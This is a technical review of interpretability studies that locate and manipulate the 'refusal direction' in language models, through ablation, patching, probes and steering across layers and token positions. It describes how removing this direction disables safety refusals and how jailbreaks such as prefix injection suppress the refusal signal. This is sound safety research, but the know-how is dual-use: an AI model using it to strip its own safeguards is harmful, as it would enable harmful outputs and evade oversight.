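Siu and colleagues looked for a set of components where ablating the refusal direction would be enough to block refusal. For each model, they took the best single layer from their sweep and listed every component before it: the embedding and the attention and MLP steps of all earlier layers. They ablated the direction from each component's output before it joined the residual stream. Then they dropped components from the list one at a time, as long as the intervention still removed most of the projection and each drop lowered success by no more than five percentage points.

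| Model | Components before the chosen layer | Attention steps kept | MLPs kept | Effect compared with ablating the stream | Success when ablating only the other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 88% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 91% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 101% | 17.8% |

Between 28% and 48% of the components were enough to reproduce most or all of the effect. Ablating the remaining components did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi. In Qwen, ablating them still produced some harmful replies, and Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen represents refusal more redundantly.

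Together, the selected components account for only 50% to 63% of the refusal vector, so other components write the rest. To block refusal, researchers only need to bring the signal below the level at which later layers respond. In the invented model, ablating the output of layer 4 alone lowers the projection from 5 to 2 and stops refusal, although layer 3 also writes along the direction.

The sets are not unique either. When the researchers repeated the search, choosing randomly between equally dispensable components, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run and the rest varied.

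The search is also a real example of the problem with leaving one layer out. At the start, when the researchers were ablating many components together, sparing any one of them barely changed the success rate. Individual components clearly mattered only after the researchers had shortened the list. This is partly by design, because the search stops when sparing any other component would lower the success rate too much, but it confirms that a component can look dispensable because so many others are also being ablated.

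In all four models, attention made the largest single contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, even though the selected sets contain more MLPs. The MLPs generally wrote along the refusal direction on both kinds of prompt, while attention did so mainly on harmful ones. An output that is the same for both kinds of prompt cancels in the difference in means but still raises the projection onto the refusal direction. Ablating an MLP can therefore help block refusal even if the MLP does little to distinguish the prompts.

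Two of Qwen's MLPs, at layers 12 and 14, contributed negatively to the difference in means, yet taking either off the list lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. This may be because they push towards refusal on every prompt, but slightly less on harmful ones.

In Qwen and Mistral, an attention step 7 to 10 layers before the chosen layer contributed more than many later components, so the layer where a direction is easiest to extract can come well after the layer that produced much of it. But no single component produces the whole vector. When Siu and colleagues compared the components' outputs entry by entry, the largest values appeared in different places for different components, so the refusal direction seems to emerge from their sum.

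The choice of where to ablate can also affect how well an experiment isolates refusal. In Phi-4 Mini, ablating every component before the chosen layer lowered the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by 22 points. Ablating only the selected components, and only along the largest entries of the vector, lowered it by 2 points. In the other three models, each intervention lowered the score by less than 2 points. A drop in refusals after broad ablation may therefore sometimes reflect general damage to the model as well as the loss of the refusal signal.

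### Models without attention, and directions from component outputs

Models without attention can also have a refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared transformers with state-space models, which use a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information from token to token. They fitted a rotation that aligns the activations of Llama-3.1 8B with those of Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space.

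Removing the translated direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful requests with an unsafe reply from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing the model's own direction had about the same effect (41.5%), while removing a random direction did not increase the share (9.0%). In Zamba2 7B, which combines state-space blocks with attention, removing the translated direction from the state-space outputs raised the share from 8.9% to 93.3%, but removing it from the attention outputs raised it only to 16.7%.

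Bosco and Srinivasan also examined where to compute the direction. Most studies use the residual stream. The alternative is to use the output of one component before it is added to the stream.

For this test they used prefix injection, a jailbreak that tells a model to begin its reply with a compliant phrase. It produced unsafe replies to 98% of harmful requests in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral 7B. They then added a refusal direction of the same length in three ways and measured how many replies were still unsafe:

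| Where they computed the direction | Where they added it | Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component output | Component output | 6% | 15% |
| Component output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the place where researchers compute the direction matters and the place where they add it does not. However, "place" here means the component's output or the residual stream at the same depth. In Falcon-Mamba the two are mathematically equivalent, since each layer adds only one output y to the stream:

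x + (y + v) = (x + y) + v

The identical 6% results are therefore expected, and they do not show that researchers could add the vector at any layer. Bosco and Srinivasan select layers separately for each model and report that copying one model's settings to another fails.

At the strength that gave the 100% result, the direction from the residual stream made Falcon-Mamba produce repetitive text, which the automated judge counted as unsafe. A weaker addition worked well in Llama-3.1 8B, where a vector from the residual stream with 5% of the stream's usual length reduced unsafe replies from 27.5% to 7.5%, and all the output remained coherent. At the same strength, the direction from the attention output reduced them only to 20%. Each figure comes from just 40 prompts.

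The paper's abstract states that a direction from the summed stream does not control refusals. This claim is too strong given the Llama result, and it conflicts with many experiments, including those of 2024, in which such directions work. The results do suggest that directions from the stream can be applied over a narrower range of strengths before the text breaks down.

The main experiments generated only 64 tokens per reply. With 256-token replies, even for the better directions, the strength that had worked in Falcon-Mamba left only about 10% of the output coherent, and no strength tested both restored refusal and kept the text readable.

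Adding a direction computed from MLP outputs also reduced unsafe replies, from 100% to 0% in Mistral and from 27.5% to 2.5% in Llama-3.1 8B, and the text was fully coherent. An MLP processes each token separately, so a usable refusal direction need not come from a component that moves information between tokens. An MLP can act on information that attention has already brought to the token.

### Patching one layer at a time

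Patching gives a different profile across layers. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) studied why models sometimes refuse a harmful claim but accept the same claim as a question followed by an affirmation. The effect first appeared in image generators, which were more willing to draw a sign with a question and a check mark than a sign with the direct statement. The study then reproduced it with text in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes."

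The sweep used 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. At each layer, Xu and colleagues copied the activations of the last two prompt tokens from the run on the statement into the run on the affirmed question. They measured how much of the difference in first-token scores between the two runs this removed:

| Layer | Median share of the gap closed | Cases that switched to the statement's first token |
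|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | 0.03 or less | 0 of 13 |
| 33 | 0.13 | 0 of 13 |
| 37 | 0.40 | 4 of 13 |
| 45 | 0.47 | 6 of 13 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 8 of 13 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 9 of 13 |
| 52 | 0.88 | 12 of 13 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 13 of 13 |

The effect was nearly flat from layer 51 to layer 60. Another 14 cases gave a similar profile.

Patching still has an effect after later layers have read the direction, whereas ablation does not. Suppose that in the invented model, a milder version of the prompt makes layers 3 and 4 write only 1 each, so the total is 2 and the model does not refuse. Patching in the original prompt's activations after layer 3 gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is still too low. Patching after layer 4 gives 5 and causes refusal. Patching after layer 5 or any later layer also causes refusal, because it copies the refusal that layer 5 has already triggered.

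The plateau in Qwen3.5 therefore cannot show where the model stops using the refusal direction. At the last layer, the patched activations directly determine the first token, so the result is automatic. The weak effect before layer 24 is more informative, but it may only mean that the relevant information had not yet reached the last two tokens. The sweep also measures only the first token, which may change without affecting whether the full reply is a refusal.

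In other experiments, Xu and colleagues tested complete replies at layer 52, which they had chosen from a range of only five layers. At each of the five, replacing a refused statement's activations with those of the question over the last 22 prompt tokens removed refusal in all seven test cases. They describe layer 52 as effective but not uniquely so.

At this layer they copied the statement's activations at the last 21 prompt tokens into the affirmed question's run, and refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. They then added only the part of the change that lay along the line between the statement and the plain question, which restored refusal in 11 cases. From separate prompts, they had computed a refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between refused and accepted prompts. When they removed the added part's component along this direction at the last two tokens, refusal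 returned in only 1 case. The change thus seems to affect refusal largely through the refusal direction.

Layer 52 has a relative depth of 0.81, just outside the range that the 2024 rule searches, yet a change along the refusal direction still affected the remaining layers. In Qwen 1.8B, by contrast, ablations after layer 17 of 24 (a relative depth of 0.71) hardly affected refusal. The models differ greatly in size and training, and the prompts may matter too. Xu and colleagues selected cases in which a small change of wording switched the model between refusing and answering. A late change in the activations could probably switch the model's response in such cases more easily than it could for an openly harmful request.

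## Token position, and harmfulness as distinct from refusal

Identifying a direction requires both a source layer and a token position. Every token in the prompt has its own residual stream, so layer 12, for example, has a separate activation for each token. Information that the model computes at one token is present only there until attention copies it to later tokens.

Suppose a model finishes recognising a request as harmful at layer 6, at the request's last token. At layer 9, an attention head copies this result to the last template token, where the layer 10 MLP converts it into a refusal signal. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts would then emerge at layer 6 for the request's last token and at layer 9 for the last template token, while the refusal signal itself would appear only at layer 10.

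### The positions selected in 2024

Arditi and colleagues selected position -1 in nine of their 13 models, -5 in three and -2 in one. The chat templates show which tokens these are:

| Position | Models | Token |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B, Yi 34B, Gemma 7B | The line break that ends the template |
| -1 | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | The end of a closing tag, or the space after it |
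| -2 | Gemma 2B | The word "model", which names the next speaker |
| -5 | Yi 6B, Llama-3 8B and 70B | The marker that ends the user's turn |

Llama-2's older template has no header for the reply, only a tag that closes the request. The 2024 paper shows this template as text without dividing it into tokens, so the exact token at position -1 is uncertain. The Yi entries are based on the assumption that each marker is a single token.

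The three directions from position -5 come from the first token after the request, and most of the others come from the last token before the reply. The template does not determine which position is selected, since Yi 6B and Yi 34B share a template but differ in selected position, as do the two Gemma models.

Arditi and colleagues ablated and added each candidate at every token position, so the source position only determined which vector they used. Taking the vector from the end-of-turn marker, at position -5, therefore doesn't show that Llama-3's refusal is determined there. Llama-3 computes the first word of its reply at position -1, and information at position -5 can affect that word only through attention. However, a candidate taken from position -1 can score well for the wrong reason because it is so close to the reply, as in COSMIC's false peak.

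### Refusal without the end of the template

The 2024 grid had no candidate directions from the tokens of the request itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied those tokens in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families. They had noticed that the models refuse less when the post-instruction tokens are missing. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 100% to 85.3% in one model, from 96% to 58.9% in another and from 98% to 81.3% in the third. Without the closing tag, for example, Llama-2 began writing a tutorial on tricking people into doing things they don't want to do.

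Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations on the request are the same with or without the tokens that follow it. The additional refusals with the full template must therefore depend on what the model computes at the post-instruction tokens. But even the model with the largest drop still refused most harmful prompts, so refusal does not depend entirely on these tokens. The comparison may also exaggerate their role, because developers train chat models on complete templates, and a truncated one could weaken refusal simply because it is unfamiliar.

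### Grouping by harm and grouping by refusal

Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last post-instruction token, position -1. Both tokens can draw on the whole request. At each layer and each of the two positions, they averaged the activations on harmful prompts that the model refused, and did the same for harmless prompts that it answered. They scored any other activation h by comparing it with the two averages:

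s(h) = cos(h, μ refused harmful) − cos(h, μ answered harmless)

A positive score places the prompt with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score with the answered harmless ones. For example, if the average activation is (1, 2) for the refused harmful prompts and (2, 1) for the answered harmless ones, an activation of (2, 3) has cosines of 0.99 and 0.87 with them. Its score is the difference, 0.12, so it goes with the refused harmful prompts.

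The score is most useful on prompts that the model handles wrongly. Llama-3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. If the activation reflects harmfulness, this prompt should score like a harmless one, and if it reflects refusal, it should score like a harmful one. Harmful prompts that the model answers provide the opposite test. On average, the results depended on the token:

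| Prompts | Last token of the request | Last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | With the refused harmful prompts | With the answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | With the answered harmless prompts | With the refused harmful prompts |

Prompts thus group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by harmfulness held broadly across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because Llama-2 is less capable and needs more layers to reach a decision, but they did not test this explanation. Refusal can therefore emerge at different depths in models of similar size, even when measured at the same token position.

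They also scored the two tokens before the end of the request and all the template tokens, averaging over layers 9 to 20. Both kinds of mishandled prompt grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request. The 2024 direction for Llama-3 8B comes from the next token, the end-of-turn marker.

The choice of prompts could explain part of the pattern. With the full template, the models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so for position -1 the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, a broader set with some categories that the models often answer. For the end of the request, they could use prompts that the model answers when the template is cut short, and these are easier to find in the first two sets. The answered harmful prompts at position -1 may therefore have been milder, and milder prompts would look more like harmless ones whatever the activations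 represent.

The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the prompts used to compute the harmless average, so a shared style could pull them towards that average. But this would happen at both positions, and at position -1 they still grouped with the refused harmful prompts. Style and wording probably do contribute to the grouping in the earliest layers, where the model has done little to combine the words of a request into a meaning.

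### Reply inversion

Clustering shows what researchers can read from an activation, but not what the model does with it. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a direction at each position and used it to steer the model:

harmfulness direction = mean on harmful prompts − mean on harmless prompts, at the last token of the request

refusal direction = mean on refused prompts − mean on answered prompts, at the last post-instruction token

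In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but this does not prove that they serve different functions, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular vectors can both control refusal.

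The reply-inversion task separates harmfulness from refusal by making them call for opposite words. In one example prompt, the user wants to make a cake, and the model is instructed to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should then produce "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should produce "No".

| Request | Normal answer | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
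|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it changes the answer to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it changes the answer to "No" | Subtracting it generally leaves "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction did not reinforce "No", as it would have if the direction simply promoted refusal. Ordinary requests could not rule out that explanation, because a model gives the same reply whether it treats a cake recipe as dangerous or simply declines. Reply inversion is stronger evidence than clustering because it changes the activation and produces a result that only one of the two explanations predicts.

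The size of the effect depends on the kind of harm. In one test, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2 and harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence. They subtracted harmfulness directions computed from various categories and recorded how often the model answered "No" at the best layer:

| Category used to compute the direction | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
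| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

A general harmfulness direction changed only about half of the answers. In the same model, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The model seems to represent harm at the end of the request in more detail than refusal at the end of the template.

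Token position mattered here too. The researchers computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference at several neighbouring tokens, and the difference at the last token of the request changed the most answers in both Llama-3 and Qwen2.

One weakness is that Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the template. Applying the refusal direction at the token that produces the answer could push the model towards "No" and hide a change in how it classifies the request. In an example from the slides, adding the refusal direction to the question about making a bomb gives the answer "No", which would literally mean that the request is harmless.

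The researchers also applied the refusal direction to the request's tokens alone, with almost no effect. This suggests that the direction does not change the judgement of harm, but the test is inconclusive because a vector computed at a template token may work badly on the tokens of a request.

A reader commenting on the forum post about the paper raised a different objection. Answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, so if the refusal direction produces "No" here, it may not represent declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting words associated with refusal. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", results would be mixed, and the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline the request.

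### Whether the contrast can tell the two apart

Both directions come from nearly the same comparison, in which harmfulness and refusal mostly vary together. One could therefore object that subtracting the means cannot show that one vector represents harmfulness and the other refusal.

The objection is right that the subtraction alone does not separate harmfulness from refusal. The evidence for calling one direction harmfulness and the other refusal comes from the mishandled prompts and reply inversion, which do separate them. The same subtraction can still pick up different mixtures at different tokens, if harmfulness is more prominent at one and refusal at the other. Zhao and colleagues cite a related result from Siu and colleagues, who compared harmful and harmless prompts that the model had all refused. The difference in means at the post-instruction position then did not reliably induce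 refusal, which suggests that the usual vector induces refusal mainly through its refusal component.

The mixture also seems to change with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. In Llama-3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12, where the researchers describe them as tightly coupled, and then dropped. The separation was clearest in layers 20 to 28.

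Selection methods also find the refusal direction at about layer 12 in this model. At that depth, the selected vector could represent harmfulness nearly as much as refusal, even though it comes from a template token.

This finding seems hard to reconcile with the average cosine of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues report. However, an average can be low even if the cosine is high at a few layers, and their slides give the figure for Llama-2, an older model. The prompts may also matter. Chua and colleagues took the harmful prompts from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. Any difference in style between these sources would become part of both directions and make them more alike.

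Other evidence for the distinction is mixed. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attempts to extract harmful replies over several messages. It found that harmfulness directions had only weak cosine similarity with directions that track whether an attack succeeds, and that directions from the request separated prompts better than directions from the template.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, however, found that harmless prompts the model wrongly refused overlapped with the prompts it answered. That matches what Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request but contradicts their finding at position -1. The paper replicates the 2024 method, which uses post-instruction tokens, so it may be a real counterexample to the position -1 finding.

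### Two judgements at one token

Vectors taken from different tokens may differ because of the tokens rather than the concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, avoided this problem by computing two directions at the same template token. In the ordinary chat models, this was the token just before the reply header (the end-of-turn marker in Llama-3.1). One direction separated refused requests from answered ones, and the other separated approving moral judgements from disapproving ones.

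| Model | Cosine between the directions | Upper end of the chance range |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Chance similarity is this high because activations at the template token vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal axes. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten axes, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one axis. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the template token in the four models studied, and more than 33 at tokens in the text in the three models listed above. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a template token is identical in every prompt while the words of the text vary.

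Refusal and moral disapproval therefore look separate at the same token in OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1. The Qwen result is much weaker and depends on how the activations are rescaled. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 also reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the moral judgement score almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. But judging whether a scenario is wrong is not quite the same as recognising a harmful request, so this result supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal only indirectly.

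Harmfulness and refusal can have separate representations and still be causally linked. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, first along a single harm direction and then along larger sets of moral directions. The effect on moral judgement kept growing with larger sets, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level produced by the harm direction alone. In that model, refusal seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and on much else outside the moral directions. In Llama-3.1, however, refusal responded to broader moral content.

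### What "refusal direction" can mean

Arditi and colleagues found that the selected vector separates harmful from harmless prompts even in base models, which have not yet learned to refuse. This suggests that the vector includes something like harmfulness. In OLMo-3, however, the direction computed from the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the chance level. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that later training built most of the refusal direction. The two results are compatible, since a small shared component can be enough to separate the prompts.

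The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect well enough, but it is misleading when researchers use the projection onto this vector to measure whether the model has recognised harm.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters for studying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Zhao and colleagues averaged their clustering score over all layers to get a harmfulness score at the end of the request and a refusal score at position -1. Nonsense suffixes and role-play instructions generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes remained high. Some persuasive rewrites, such as a hacking request presented as an educational exercise, made both scores negative. A researcher who measured only the refusal direction at position -1 would see low values in both cases and could not tell a jailbreak that hides the harm from one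 that only prevents the refusal.

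## When refusal becomes readable, and what changes in later layers

Even at a fixed token position, "the layer where refusal emerges" can refer to three different thresholds:

- The readable threshold is the first layer where a probe can predict whether the model will refuse.
- The causal threshold is the first layer whose direction makes the model refuse harmless requests when researchers add it there.
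- The wording threshold is the first layer where the words that usually open a refusal already dominate the model's prediction.

Researchers usually measure the wording threshold with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

In an invented 12-layer model that refuses to create malware, attention at layer 2 copies the topic of the request, malware, to the last token. At layer 6, an MLP writes a refusal signal if the topic is malware and the request is to create something. At layer 10, another MLP turns this signal into a high score for "I".

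Suppose researchers train probes on requests for malware and on everyday questions. A probe can predict refusal perfectly after layer 2, because the model refuses every training prompt about malware. But adding the layer-2 direction to a question about the capital of France doesn't cause a refusal, since the question doesn't ask the model to create anything. Adding the direction from after layer 6 does cause a refusal. The logit lens shows "I" only after layer 10, so the thresholds are at layers 2, 6 and 10.

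The layer-2 probe has learned the topic rather than refusal, so it would wrongly predict a refusal for "How do I remove malware?" Researchers can expose this by testing the probe on such questions. They can also check how much better the probe does than a classifier trained only on the prompt text.

### Readable early, effective later

A real model shows a similar gap. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied language models with an added speech input. They recorded 588 harmful prompts as speech and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as one about how security teams contain malware. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers, they computed a difference-in-means direction at layers 8, 14, 16 and 20. Projections onto this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at every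 layer tested, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.997.

They then ablated each layer's direction at that layer only, testing on categories of harm they had not used to compute it. Their refusal margin is the logarithm of the ratio of a refusing first token's probability to a compliant one's. It averaged 6.85 without intervention, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusal.

| Layer | Change in the refusal margin |
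|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 |
| 14 | −2.51 |
| 16 | −7.10 |
| 17 | −9.19 |
| 20 | −5.43 |

Adding the layer-16 direction to harmless prompts raised the margin by 7.24. The contrast was readable at layer 8, but ablation had a large effect only several layers later.

This leaves the exact causal threshold uncertain. Ablation at layer 8 may fail because later layers write the direction again, and adding the layer-8 direction might still cause refusal. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. That drop is consistent with later layers rewriting the direction, but the range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

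The probe results may also partly reflect phrasing, because the harmless prompts came from templates while the harmful ones were worded more naturally. With natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still stronger than the effect at layer 8, which was only −0.03.

### The probe sweep in EmoRSS

*EmoRSS* tests more directly where refusal becomes readable, because its probes predict refusal instead of harmfulness. The researchers collected 512 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and used 256 of them to train a probe at every layer. The probes read the last token of the template. They performed best at layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B, with a ROC-AUC of 0.998, and at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, with 0.990.

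In Llama-3.1 8B, this peak comes about ten layers after the source layers that selection methods usually choose. However, a probe can work before the layer where it is most accurate. For example, its accuracy could already be close to the peak at layer 12 and still rise slightly until layer 22.

The mix of prompts also explains much of the high scores. Llama refused all the harmful requests in the researchers' validation set and about 17% of the harmless ones. If the training set had the same proportions, a probe that perfectly detected harmfulness and nothing else would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.93. For Qwen, it would be about 0.96. The actual probes scored higher, but by a much smaller margin than their scores alone suggest.

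Token position had a small effect that grew with depth. In the early and middle layers, the end of the user's turn predicted refusal about as well as the end of the template. From layer 15 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen, the end of the template predicted it better at every layer. This fits the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that, at the end of the template, prompts group by whether the model refuses them, although the gap between the two positions was only about 0.01 at the selected layers.

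Adding the probe's direction raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, while adding a random direction lowered them to 15.6%. In Qwen, both directions raised refusals from 6.3% to 8.9%. Although the intervention was fairly weak, and the probe's direction shifted Qwen's first-token scores somewhat more than the random one did, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the direction controls refusal in both models.

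The researchers had more success with a correction built from 32 internal features, which reduced refusals of harmless but emotionally worded requests. They compared three places to apply it:

| Layer of the correction | Refusals in Llama-3.1 8B | Refusals in Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Layer with the best probe | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Adjacent layer | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Final layer | 16.2% | 24.5% |

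Intervening worked well at the best probe layer but poorly at the final layer. The comparison includes no layer from the first half of either model, so it cannot show whether intervening earlier would have worked as well.

### Three phases of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless task because its text sounds harmful. For example, a model might refuse to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* describes three phases of this behaviour in Llama-3.1 8B, based on five tasks including translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing.

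A probe can identify the task in the early layers, with 80% accuracy at layer 1 and 99% by layer 6. This requires little processing, because each task has a fixed instruction such as "Translate the following sentence". Another probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from layer 1. According to the paper, this probe may have learned differences in wording, since the two sets of prompts came from different sources. A probe that distinguished over-refused prompts from answered ones improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers.

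In the middle layers, activations cluster by task, most distinctly at layer 12, with a silhouette score of 0.45. Within each task, over-refused and answered prompts separated most clearly at a later layer, but with a score of only 0.17. Over-refusal therefore looks like a small shift within a task's cluster. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, separation by task also peaked at an earlier layer than separation between over-refused and answered prompts.

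According to the paper, attention heads in the late layers commit the model to refusing. To test this, the researchers patched the output of one head on an answered prompt into the run on a refused prompt, at the last token. Patching each of the three strongest heads, at layers 29 and 30, reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals. On harmful prompts, patching any of the 15 heads tested reversed none of ten refusals.

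The evidence for the late phase is much weaker than for the other two. A few reversals by the strongest heads could partly be luck, since anyone testing many heads will find some that seem to work. Steering at layer 30 had a larger effect, reducing over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. But layer 30 of 32 is well past the 0.8 depth cut-off, so steering there may have worked mainly by changing the opening words of the response.

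### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The researchers removed the 250 features most relevant to each kind of refusal, one layer at a time. A judge model then rated how far each reply complied, from 0 to 5.

| Layer | Change on harmful requests | Change on questions about the model |
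|---|---|---|
| 9 of 42 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 of 42 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 of 42 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The paper concludes that the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms, one acting from layer 9 and the other from layer 20. The increase for harmful requests at layer 20 is reasonably well supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.50. The evidence for the other mechanism is weaker, with an interval at layer 20 from −0.15 to 0.55, and each test used only about 20 prompts. If the difference at layer 9 is real, one possible reason is that words such as "your system prompt" are almost enough to identify these questions.

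Removing the harmful-content features at layer 31 often changed how the model declined. The model sometimes warned that the request was dangerous instead of saying it could not provide instructions. Outright refusals fell from 100% to 75%, but softer deflections accounted for 15 of those 25 percentage points. Removing the features at layer 20 reduced outright refusals to 70%, and deflections accounted for only 5 of the 30 points. At layer 9, the top features for harmful requests concerned step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they concerned apologies and safety warnings.

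However, a direction in the middle of the model can affect how the model explains a refusal as well as whether it refuses. The researchers also added a harmful-content direction at layer 20 while the model processed questions about itself. The model still mostly refused, but the rate of safety-related expressions rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With a random direction of the same size, the rate stayed between 1.1 and 2.2.

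### A last-layer direction for opening words

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives the clearest example of a wording direction, though it concerns admitting ignorance, not safety. Qwen3 1.7B was asked 784 factual questions and declined 147 of them, nearly always beginning with "As of". Probes that distinguished these refusals from wrong answers improved with depth and performed best at the last layer, 28.

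Unlike the EmoRSS sweep, this study compared its probes with classifiers that saw only the question. The layer-28 probe was 89.4% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the best text classifier and 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". The best text classifier thus achieved more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. The remaining 7.4 percentage points suggest that the activations also contain information about what the model is about to do.

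Adding this direction mainly changed the opening word, as expected from its token scores. When the added vector was about as long as the activation itself, 97% of replies to questions the model had previously gotten wrong began with refusal words, but only 30% were actual refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing any activation, produced refusals in 37% of cases.

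*First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to a reasoning model and found that "Okay" and "Alright" dominated the last three layers whether or not the model later refused. The first token therefore can't be used to find the layer at which refusal wording emerges in such a model.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares admitting ignorance with refusing for safety, using separate directions in Qwen3 4B for unclear questions, missing knowledge and safety. The directions for missing knowledge and safety were relatively similar in the middle layers, where interventions worked. Subtracting the direction for unclear questions reduced refusals due to missing knowledge but barely affected safety refusals. Safety and ignorance may share part of a mechanism in the middle layers, but these results don't establish that they share a direction for the response's opening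 words in the final layers.

### A similar order at different depths

The main results, arranged by relative depth, show why the studies can seem to disagree:

| Result | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe identifies the task with 99% accuracy | Llama-3.1 8B | 6 of 32 | 0.19 | *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* |
| Task clusters are most distinct | Llama-3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* |
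| Removing harmful-content features has a clear effect | Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 | *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* |
| Single-layer ablation has its largest effect | Qwen2.5-Omni | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | Foo and Lee |
| A probe predicts refusal best | Llama-3.1 8B | 22 of 32 | 0.69 | *EmoRSS* |
| Removing features often changes the wording | Gemma 2 9B | 31 of 42 | 0.74 | *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* |
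| Single heads occasionally reverse over-refusal | Llama-3.1 8B | 25 to 30 of 32 | 0.78 to 0.94 | *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* |
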